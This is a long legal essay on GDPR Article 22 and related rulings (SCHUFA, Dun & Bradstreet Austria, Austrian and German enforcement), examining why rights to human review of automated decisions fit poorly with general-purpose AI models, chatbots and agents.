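# Why rights to human review of automated decisions do not reach general-purpose and frontier AI

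## The right to human review and the conditions for using it

A right to human review of automated decisions lets a person ask a human to look again at a decision that a machine has made about them. Fuller versions also let the person give their side and contest the outcome. Here, "review right" covers all of these protections, and "decision subject" means the person the decision is about. The best-known review right is in Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Its standard examples are loan and job applications. It is much less clear that the right covers the AI systems companies now also build to write, program, browse the web and operate other software.

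### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. Software compares her income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers and refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the first example of an automated decision in recital 71 of the European Union's GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles.

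She does not know why the bank refused. The Dutch legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) used the same example in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, noting that such a customer can see neither the reason for the refusal nor whether the system turns down a disproportionate share of, say, women. So she begins by asking for information. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the bank must tell her that it uses automated decision-making and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the extent of that duty in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, the ruling lets the bank keep its algorithm secret but requires it to explain its procedure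 well enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how.

The bank's answer shows that the software counted a debt she cleared last year as unpaid. She sends the receipt and asks for a person to reconsider. A loan officer with the authority to overrule the software reads her letter, corrects the record and approves the loan. If the officer had reviewed the file properly and still thought the loan too risky, the refusal would have stood. Helbing explains that contesting a decision entitles her to a serious reassessment by a person, but does not cancel the decision or oblige a private lender to lend.

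### What Article 22 provides

The article opens with a broad rule that a person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This wording suggests an individual entitlement that somebody has to claim. Helbing instead reads it as a prohibition that binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains, because a company could otherwise count on its customers not knowing their rights. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes a similar line in its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, stating that such processing is lawful only in the cases that the GDPR lists.

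An organisation may let a machine decide alone in three cases: if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Helbing takes "necessary" to mean indispensable and not merely useful, but he applies the test to the decision and not to its automation. A bank cannot lend without deciding whether to lend, so on his fairly generous reading of the contract exception, the bank in the example may use software even though an employee could do the same work.

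Where the basis is a contract or consent, the "controller" (the body that decides why and how to process the personal data, here the bank) must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where the basis is a law, that law must contain the safeguards, which can differ from one country to the next. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision, but the article itself does not, and Helbing concludes that the GDPR contains no general duty to give reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation for high-risk systems. The controller may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

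This layout makes the review right rather narrow. The three safeguards apply only to decisions that a machine takes alone and that an exception permits. If a loan officer has already examined the application properly, the decision is not solely automated, and the right to human intervention does not apply. If no exception applies, the decision was unlawful from the start, and the person's complaint is that the bank broke the rule, rather than a request for it to look again.

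### From the 1995 directive to Colorado

Before the GDPR, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already protected people against certain decisions that a machine alone had taken. The European Commission had proposed the directive in 1990 because it feared that diverging national data protection laws would hinder the EU's internal market. Lawyers came to regard Article 15 as a dead letter that hardly anyone used. Few companies complied with the directive as a whole because the fines were so small, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019). The paper cites the French regulator's 2017 fine against Facebook, which was the maximum available at 150,000 euros. The GDPR raised the possible fines to eight figures, and Hoofnagle and colleagues also find in it a clear preference for keeping humans in decision-making.

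The article's narrow conditions are probably part of the reason it was rarely used. Small fines explain why the directive as a whole was neglected, but not why this article was. The GDPR kept most of the conditions but dropped one. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that the directive required no safeguards where the decision granted the person's request. The firm suggests that this exemption may have been removed because a lender could have offered credit on harsh terms and then claimed to have granted what the customer asked for.

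The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The national governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the 2016 text remains the law.

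Colorado's statute follows the same pattern. The legislature passed an artificial intelligence act in 2024 and re-enacted it in May 2026, to apply from January 2027. Its central term is the "consequential decision", which the 2024 version defined as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person obtains something like a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. That version also let people correct the data behind an adverse decision and appeal it, with human review where technically feasible. Both the trigger and the remedy are close to the European ones. Kaminski and Urban had urged American lawmakers to adopt such a remedy, in addition to rules for whole systems, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021).

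### The conditions

The loan applicant's request succeeded because six conditions held. The bank processed personal data about an identifiable person; it made a decision; the decision was fully automated; it seriously affected her; she could find the organisation responsible; and that organisation could still change the outcome. The first five conditions are based on the GDPR's wording, and the last is inferred from it.

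The European Union defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The definition is broad, and an online identifier or location data can be enough to make someone identifiable. It excludes anonymous information and information about companies. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council wants to keep the definition but add a provision on when a person counts as identifiable. That could slightly change which information is covered, but the information would still have to concern a person.

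The GDPR does not define "decision". Helbing interprets it as a choice between at least two alternatives that affects the outside world and concerns an individual case. General rules and mere recommendations do not qualify. The software can be very simple, but it has to evaluate something about the person, so a door lock that only matches a fingerprint does not make a decision. He adds that the person must be subject to the result, meaning that someone else has set the rules and the person has no substantial influence over them, so someone who programs their own thermostat is not subject to its results.

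A decision is solely automated if no human with real power to change the result uses that power. A bank's decisions still fall under Article 22 if an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, only scans documents, or only checks random samples. Helbing treats a high rate of agreement with the software as an indication, but not proof, that nobody is really deciding, since the software may be right most of the time. Fully and partly automated decisions are hard to tell apart from outside the organisation, and the distinction may not match the risk. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that both carry many of the same dangers, because people follow a computer's recommendation when it seems infallible or when doing so reduces their own responsibility. The Court of Justice has moved the boundary between the two once, in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

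The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Ending a contract or issuing an official order changes a person's legal position. Helbing notes that refusing a loan usually does not, because the applicant had no right to the loan, but a refusal can count as a similarly significant effect. Personalised advertising and small price differences normally fall below the threshold. Helbing also places the automated pre-selection of job applicants below it, because it only prepares a human decision. This is hard to accept in the case of applicants whom the filter removes, since no human ever decides about them, and the European Union's legislators listed "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" next to the refused loan in recital 71.

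Someone also has to answer the request. Article 22 places that duty on the controller, and in the loan case the customer knows which bank turned her down. Where several organisations jointly decide why and how to process the data, she may send her request to any of them. But the GDPR does not apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so a private person who uses software to sort through information about the neighbours owes them no review. Under Recital 18, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for such processing.

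A right to contest a decision presupposes that the outcome can still be changed, because the reviewer's only power is to decide differently. No article states this condition. A bank can grant next week a loan it refused today, and an employer can reopen an application while the post is vacant. Once someone else has the job, the reviewer can at most admit the mistake, and the applicant needs a different ex post remedy, such as compensation.

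### General-purpose AI and the argument against relying on review

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer. If the bank bought its credit software, the software company is the provider, and the bank is both deployer and controller. The provider of a general-purpose model may never learn that the applicant exists. Much of what such a model produces is also an answer to the user's own question. According to Helbing, Article 22 does not cover search results that a person steers through their own input, or a language model that only gives a case handler general information.

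Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments and developers worry about them largely because of what they might make possible, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with building weapons. Some of that danger can arise before release, while the provider is still training or testing the model. At that stage the model may have no customers or applications, and it may not be used to decide anyone's case.

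An AI agent is a model-based system that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, with little human involvement in each step. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. These working terms have no legal force, but they help show where a right to human review is difficult to apply. A person harmed by an agent usually sees only the action, such as a deleted file or a cancelled booking. The decision behind it may be one of hundreds of small steps, none of which evaluated that person. The person is often a third party who neither runs the agent nor asked for the action.

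The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can have large effects across society. A wave of automated attacks on hospital computers would be an example. Before the attacks, everyone who might need a hospital bears some of the risk, and nobody can say who will be hurt. Afterwards there are victims, but the attacker's software made no decision about any of them individually.

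The right to human review begins with a decision about a person. The harms that people fear most from general-purpose AI often involve no decision about a particular person, so nobody can request a review of them, however well banks and employers handle the requests they do get. The right still applies when a general-purpose model makes such a decision. The European Union's legislators wanted data protection to be technologically neutral (recital 15 of the GDPR), and Article 22 has no exemption for these models. If a bank replaces its credit software with one and lets it refuse loans without human involvement, the applicant has the same rights as before.

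## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as a decision

The bank in the loan example ran its own software, but many lenders buy credit scores from an outside agency. It is then hard to say who made the decision, because the agency only supplies a number and the lender may only follow it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling also matters for general-purpose AI, since companies often base decisions on the output of someone else's model.

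### OQ's refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its business customers how creditworthy people are. It calculates a score for each person, the probability that they will, for example, repay a loan. To do this, it assumes that the person will behave in the same way as others who share certain characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then appealed to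 the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The judgment contains almost nothing about the lender, which appears only as "a third party", so we do not know whether an employee ever looked at OQ's application. The Wiesbaden court made a general finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse consumer loan applications in almost all cases.

The Wiesbaden judges asked the CJEU whether calculating such a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The CJEU said yes, so it did not answer their second question, about German scoring law, which they had asked only in case the answer was no.

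### The Court's reasoning

The Court first considered whether a score can be a decision. It noted that, under recital 71, a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the term covers many acts that can affect a person, including the calculation of someone's creditworthiness as a probability.

The Court had no difficulty with the requirement of full automation, because the question from the Wiesbaden court already described the calculation as automated. It applied this requirement to SCHUFA's calculation, not to the bank's refusal. On that approach, a loan officer cannot make the score less automated, and the officer's actions matter only to how much effect the score has. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling the same way, explaining that even where bank employees took part, they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions,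 and that was enough.

The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals to establish the effect on the person. It held that a score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision that affects the person at least significantly. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, the doubtful point was whether a decision existed, since nobody disputed that refusing credit falls under Article 22 or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The commentary observed that the Court settled this point with the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

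The Court then considered the opposite reading, in which the score is preparation and only the bank's refusal is a decision. On that reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to OQ, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because a lender generally does not have that information. Companies could get around Article 22 by having one produce the score and another make the decision.

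Article 22 therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of its three exceptions applies. The CJEU confirmed that the prohibition holds without anyone having to invoke it, which is also Helbing's view. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring as such. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the only German provision that might authorise SCHUFA's scores. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about it, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation, and the CJEU left that point for them to decide.

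### What the test requires and what it leaves open

For a value to count as a decision, an organisation must produce it automatically from personal data about a particular person and pass it to someone else. The recipient must then draw strongly on it to enter into, perform or end a contract with that person. A forecast of defaults across a city would not qualify, however closely a bank followed it, because it is not about a particular person.

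The Court's formal answer covers only credit agencies and people's ability to pay. Its reasoning would also cover companies that sell automated rankings of job applicants or tenants, because excluding them would leave the same gap in protection. Hamburg's data protection authority said in 2023 that the ruling matters for AI outputs too. But the Court did not decide these wider questions, so extending the ruling to them is an argument from its reasoning.

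The Court did not say how much reliance on a score is enough. It describes a bank that draws strongly on the score, a score with a determining role, and refusal in almost all cases, which are different standards. The ruling presumably covers a bank that refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores, but it is unclear whether it covers one that refuses 60.

Counting refusals is also an uncertain way to measure how much lenders rely on a score. A loan officer who carefully checks income and debts might refuse nearly everyone with a low score without giving the score any weight, because the score partly reflects the same facts. The CJEU did not have to address this problem because it took the facts from the Wiesbaden court.

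Another difficulty is that an agency sells the same kind of score to many customers. One may automatically refuse applicants who score below a fixed value, while another treats the score as one consideration among several. Under the Court's test, the score is a decision when the first customer uses it and probably just information when the second does, although the agency has done the same thing for both and may not know how either customer uses the score.

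### Binns and Veale on decisions in several stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale foresaw much of this in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), which examined how Article 22 applies to processes that combine automated and manual stages. They described five complications and doubted that courts or regulators could find clear and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases.

It had been unclear which stage of a process counts as the decision. For credit scores, the CJEU ruled that an early stage can be a decision in its own right, even if another organisation acts later. The ruling also dealt with Binns and Veale's concern that focusing on the final step distracts from the importance of earlier ones, because the Court was worried that counting only the last act would leave a gap in protection.

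They also pointed out that an automated stage can close off outcomes before a human is involved. Suppose an employer's software discards 900 of 1,000 applications and a manager reads the remaining 100 with care. Under the ruling, an automated stage that nearly always determines the result can count as a decision, but the Court did not say what happens when a stage narrows the outcomes less. Because the Court refused to treat the score as mere preparation, Helbing's view that automated pre-selection of applicants falls outside Article 22 is harder to accept. He could answer that the employer in this example runs both stages, so the applicant already knows whom to ask and the argument about a gap between two companies is weaker.

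Binns and Veale raised two questions that remain open. The first is whether reliance on a score should be measured across all applicants or for each person. A bank might reject the weakest applications by machine and send the rest to its staff for proper review. Across all applicants, it might not rely very strongly on the score, but for the people rejected by machine it relies on the score entirely. The second question is whether an effect has to occur or only has to be possible. OQ had been refused a loan, so the Court had no reason to consider whether a person whose score helped them is also subject to a decision.

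### What the person must be told

After SCHUFA, a person can send an Article 15 request to the credit agency itself. The CJEU explained what the agency must include in its reply in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case it had suspended until it decided SCHUFA.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian federal court held in October 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, considered the agency's duty fulfilled, although the agency had sent her nothing further. CK went to court again, and the judges noticed that the information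 the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, which did not match the assessment.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Without one, she could not usefully give her side or contest the decision. The ruling is compatible with Helbing's conclusion that the GDPR contains no general duty to give reasons, because the right depends on the decision being automated in the sense of Article 22.

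An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also recommended a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the calculation. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant in the earlier example could be told in one sentence that the software would have approved her loan if it had recorded her old debt as paid.

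An agency that believes the answer would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. Less than two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association about the judgment. An Austrian court has since applied the judgment and rejected a credit agency's claim that trade secrets protected its scoring details, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

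### Enforcement since the ruling

The clearest application of SCHUFA so far is also Austrian. In October 2023 a service company applied to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on behalf of a man who had asked it to find him electricity and gas contracts. PPC Land reports that the supplier sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a refusal at 13:30. The supplier had automatically fetched his score of 403 from the credit agency KSV1870, whose higher scores mean greater risk, and it apparently refused everyone who scored 400 or more.

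He complained with the help of noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation, and the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided the case in September. KSV1870 argued that it only supplied information and had no influence on the supplier's criteria, and that it had calculated the score before the SCHUFA ruling. The authority rejected both arguments. It found that the score was a decisive factor in the refusal, if not the only one, and that the CJEU's interpretation also covers earlier events unless the Court limits how far back it applies.

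The authority found that both companies had made an automated decision about him, but only KSV1870 had broken Article 22. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts because the authority considered checking every application by hand economically unreasonable. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and at half an hour each, checking them would have taken 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had no contract with him and never intended to enter into one, and it had neither his consent nor a law authorising the scoring.

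This is a generous reading of "necessary". Helbing asks only whether the decision is necessary for the contract, whereas the Datenschutzbehörde also considered whether the company could realistically have decided without a machine. But its answer depended on the number of applications, so the exception becomes easier to use as a company grows, and a supplier with 50 applications a month could hardly rely on it.

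The man did get reviews of a kind. The supplier offered him another, less favourable tariff almost three months later, after he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. KSV1870 rechecked the score by hand and lowered it to 337, well below the supplier's apparent limit, but a credit agency cannot reopen a contract that another company has refused. He objected that he could use his rights only after the refusal. The authority answered that the safeguards work this way because people are very unlikely to want a favourable decision reviewed. This nearly answers Binns and Veale's question about merely possible effects, at least for the safeguards.

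The authority ordered both companies to explain their decisions properly within four weeks. It also prohibited KSV1870 from scoring the man for automated decisions unless he consents. The ban covers only his data, so other people would have to file their own complaints. The decision was not final, according to noyb (2025), which expected the companies to appeal. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that in Germany, the Bremen Regional Court awarded 1,000 euros to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance.

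Five days after the Austrian decision, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing and then failed to explain the refusals adequately when they asked. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it.

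*Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (Clyde & Co, 2025) presents the case as a practical consequence of SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, and the blog datenschutz notizen describes it as applying the SCHUFA principles. The commissioner's announcement mentions neither judgment nor any outside score. The company seems to have refused the customers itself, which recital 71 already covered, and the fine was for poor explanations. Dun & Bradstreet is therefore the closer precedent, though the commissioner may not have needed that judgment either. Six months before the SCHUFA ruling, Berlin's data protection commissioner announced in *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) that she had fined a bank 300,000 euros over an unexplained automatic refusal of a credit card.

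## When the output of a general-purpose model counts as a decision

A credit score is fairly easy to test against Article 22 of the GDPR, because a company produces it about one person for one known purpose. A chatbot may rank job applicants for one user and suggest a recipe to the next. Whether its output counts as an automated decision depends largely on how people use it, which the company behind the model often doesn't know.

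### The case for a broad reading

On 7 December 2023, the day of the SCHUFA ruling, Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, supported a broad reading. In the press release *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), he argued that "what applies to Schufa scores also applies to the output of artificial intelligence".

Fuchs concluded that an AI system's suggestion can itself be the decision if it plays a decisive role in the outcome. When an employer uses AI to pre-sort applications, or a hospital uses it to pick out patients who would suit a study, the result is formally only a suggestion. But he reasoned that if the system developed its own criteria and hardly anyone can understand them, whoever signs off on the result has to trust it blindly, much as lenders trust the credit score.

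The SCHUFA judgment gives this argument considerable support. The Court of Justice looked at what the score did to the loan application, and its reasoning did not depend on the score being a number or on the statistical method behind it. The problem may be even worse with language models, because a loan officer at least knows that a credit score estimates the likelihood of repayment, whereas a recruiter who asks a chatbot for the "best" candidates may not know what it has measured. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also read the ruling broadly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. In their view, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

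The press release indicates how an authority that can impose fines understands the law, though it does not bind any court and appeared within hours of the judgment. Fuchs also set a demanding standard for the person who makes the final decision. That person needs expertise and enough time, must be able to understand the logic of the suggestion and override it, and must consider the individual's situation.

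He admitted that this standard conflicts with how autonomous AI assessments work. People can often understand and influence such a system only while its developers are still building it, so he made developers responsible for making it transparent and users responsible for checking each case. That division suits a company that builds hiring software, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer does not know which cases the model will be used for.

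### A recruiter who follows a chatbot's ranking

Suppose a recruiter receives 200 applications for one post. She uploads the CVs to a chatbot, asks for the ten best, interviews those ten and rejects the rest.

The other 190 applicants have probably been subject to an automated decision. The model evaluated each person's data, the recruiter could have read the remaining CVs but did not, and the interviews came too late to change that. Thomas Helbing's exception for a language model that only gives a case handler general information does not apply, because a ranking of named applicants is not general information.

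Small changes in how she works could lead to a different answer. If she reads all 200 CVs and uses the ranking only to choose where to start, she makes the decisions herself. If she reads 40 carefully and skims the others, it is difficult to say whether the ranking counts as a decision, because the Court did not specify how much reliance is enough.

The employer is the controller. It can invite a rejected applicant to an interview until it fills the post, so a prompt request for review could change the outcome. The chatbot company's role depends on the type of account. Under a business contract it will usually be a "processor", the GDPR's term for a body that processes personal data on behalf of a controller and on its instructions.

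If the recruiter used her own free account, the chatbot company may also keep the CVs to train its models. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, quotes a 2023 OpenAI privacy policy that allowed the company to train on what users typed unless they opted out. She argues that such use needs consent, and that users cannot give valid consent for other people's data. The applicants may therefore have a complaint against the chatbot company about the reuse of their CVs, but it would not change who gets an interview.

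### A benefits office with a model in its workflow

A benefits office connects a general-purpose model to its case software. The model reads each application and the attached letters, then drafts an approval or a refusal for a caseworker to sign.

Refusing a welfare benefit has a clearer effect on the person than refusing a loan, because an official refusal changes the claimant's legal position. The Court's formula in SCHUFA refers to contracts, which a welfare benefit is not, but that should not matter much. The office both uses the model and issues the refusal, so the case falls under the ordinary wording of Article 22.

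The remaining question is whether the caseworkers really decide. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision. In their study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, they suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps could also help a claimant. A caseworker who signs 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each file, which is hardly enough to read a medical report.

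The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making them aware of automation bias. They argue that an office whose caseworkers meet these standards could still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because the Court considered the whole process of granting a loan and not only the formal position of the person in charge.

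The office is the controller. It has no contract with the claimant to rely on, and consent is doubtful if the claimant needs the money to pay the rent, so the office needs a law that authorises the automation. Without one, the automated refusals are unlawful.

Under such a law, review probably works best in this case, because the claimant knows which office refused the benefit, and the office can reopen the file and pay the arrears.

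### A chatbot that states something false about a named person

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour, and it falsely answers that he went to prison for fraud. The answer is still personal data about him, because the definition covers false information as well as true. But nobody has decided anything about him, so he has no outcome to contest, even if the person who asked now avoids him.

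A landlord could make the same answer part of a decision. If he asks the chatbot whether the man would be a reliable tenant and rejects him mainly because of the reply, the rejection is an outcome that the landlord, as the controller, can change. The chatbot company produced the same text in both cases.

Even without a landlord, the man has rights under the GDPR that do not depend on any decision. Controllers must keep personal data accurate, and people can demand that they correct false data and, in some circumstances, erase it. The controller here is probably the chatbot company. Ruschemeier regards companies like OpenAI and Google as indisputably the controllers for training and storing their models. She finds responsibility for the output harder to assign, because users contribute the prompts. She thinks the provider may be responsible for what users generate, but that users do not share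 responsibility for the provider's processing, because they cannot delete anything from the training data or give anyone access to it.

These rights are hard to enforce. A search engine can remove a link, but a language model generates new text for every question, so correcting one answer does not correct the next. Deleting a record from the training data may not remove the information from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The man must also find out about the answer, which may have been shown only to a stranger. Ruschemeier concludes that the rights to rectification and erasure exist on paper but are unenforceable in practice.

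Regulators disagree about what can be corrected. The Hamburg authority, which took a broad view of AI decisions, believes that large language models do not store personal data. Ruschemeier objects that it has not explained how this fits with developers training them on personal data collected from the internet. If Hamburg is right, the man can still object to the false answer, but he cannot demand that the model itself be corrected.

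The privacy organisation noyb has tested these rights twice. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave wrong information about its founder, Max Schrems, and that OpenAI neither corrected the error nor told him what data it had processed. In March 2025 it filed a more serious complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was and read that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

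OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to web search, and by the time of the complaint ChatGPT no longer gave that answer. Noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. No ruling seems to be public. OpenAI has designated its Dublin office as the controller for Europe, which would normally make the Irish authority the lead regulator, but Noyb directed the complaint at the American company, arguing that the Irish office does not make the decisions about the product.

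Defamation law offers another route, but *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in the US state of Georgia, shows how narrow it can be. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The journalist soon established that this was wrong and never published it. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen. It also found that Walters had not shown sufficient fault by OpenAI or any recoverable damages.

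The warnings might help less in Europe. Ruschemeier doubts that telling people the model can make mistakes has much effect, because they tend to rely on automated answers anyway. The duty of accuracy also does not depend on whether a reader believed the statement. Walters lost his defamation claim partly because the one person who read the statement about him checked the facts. A man in Norway whose neighbours believed such a story would have a better defamation claim, though he would still have to learn that they had read it.

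### A model that nobody uses yet

A company's choice to release a newly trained model that nobody has used yet is a decision in the everyday sense, and possibly the most consequential one made about that model. It does not count as a decision under Article 22 because it does not concern an individual case. The model has not assessed anybody, and there is no recipient to draw strongly on its output.

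The training texts almost certainly contained personal data such as names and biographical details, and the company is the controller for collecting and using that data. People can ask what data it holds about them or object to the training. A successful objection covers only their own data and gives them no say over whether the company releases the model or which safeguards it builds in.

The provider has more power over the result in this case than in the other three, because it can delay or cancel the release or retrain the model. Fuchs pointed to the development phase as the time when people can understand and influence an AI system, but at that point there is no decision subject who could ask for a review.

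### Why the provider usually drops out

A job applicant has a right to human review from the employer, and a benefits claimant has one from the benefits office. The company that built the model usually does not have to provide that review.

One reason is that the provider, unlike a controller, leaves the specific purpose to each customer. The provider of the recruiter's chatbot may have thousands of business customers and no record of which ones use it for hiring. If the employer downloads a model with freely available parameters and runs it on its own servers, the developer never receives the CVs, so it is neither a controller nor a processor of the applicants' data.

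Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether the AI Act makes the provider and deployer of a high-risk system joint controllers, so that a person could bring a request to either. The Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias, and it requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. These complementary duties suggest that the two might be joint controllers. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that they are not, unless they have a specific contractual arrangement, because a company that merely supplies an AI system has no influence on the specific data processing of those who use it.

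Laux and Ruschemeier mention two rulings of the Court of Justice that could support the opposite view, but they do not think either transfers easily to AI systems. On their reading, one ruling made providing the infrastructure for data processing sufficient, but the application in that case had been developed for a public authority and a specific purpose. The other concerned IAB Europe, an advertising industry association that gave its members binding rules on how to store and process personal data.

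This seems right for a general-purpose model that a customer uses without modification, though the emphasis on the contract is a little misleading. Ruschemeier explains that the Court looks at how far each party takes part in particular phases of the processing. A provider would influence the processing, whatever the contract called it, if it adapted its model for the benefits office, helped decide which documents the model reads and set the level of risk at which the model drafts a refusal.

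The result leaves some of the gap that worried the Court in SCHUFA. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants is in a similar position to the lender in that case, because it has to explain the ranking but cannot see how the model produced it. The provider knows more about the model but has no duty to the applicant.

SCHUFA scored OQ to inform lenders about her, whereas the provider of a large language model may never have heard of the applicant. The provider also lacks the kind of list of factors and weights that SCHUFA could hand over, so making it a controller would not necessarily produce an explanation. The employer remains bound by Article 22 and cannot shift that duty to the provider. If the employer cannot explain its refusals, it should not let the chatbot make them.

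A processor must also help the controller respond to people's requests, so the benefits office can demand some help from its supplier, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such duty.

The SCHUFA argument fits better when a company sells a ranking service for recruiters that runs on someone else's model. That company has chosen a purpose, produces assessments of individuals and knows that its customers act on them. Model providers can also put themselves in this position. Ruschemeier notes that OpenAI already offers versions of ChatGPT for specific tasks, such as laundry advice and recipes. If a provider offered one for selecting job applicants, it too would have chosen a purpose. Whether it became a controller would depend on how much control it had over the processing.

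### What a reviewer could do with the output

If the rejected applicant does get a review, the reviewer has the ranking, the CVs and possibly a paragraph the chatbot generated to justify the ranking. That paragraph may not describe how the chatbot produced the ranking, because it is also generated text.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should, by an organisation's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. They study models that use a fixed set of features to predict an outcome. For example, a model might use a person's age, salary and debts to predict whether she will repay a loan. The lender approves the loan if the estimated probability of repayment exceeds a threshold. The decision can be wrong relative to the features, because the estimate or the recorded data are wrong. It can also be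 wrong about the person, if she would have repaid even though her features suggested otherwise.

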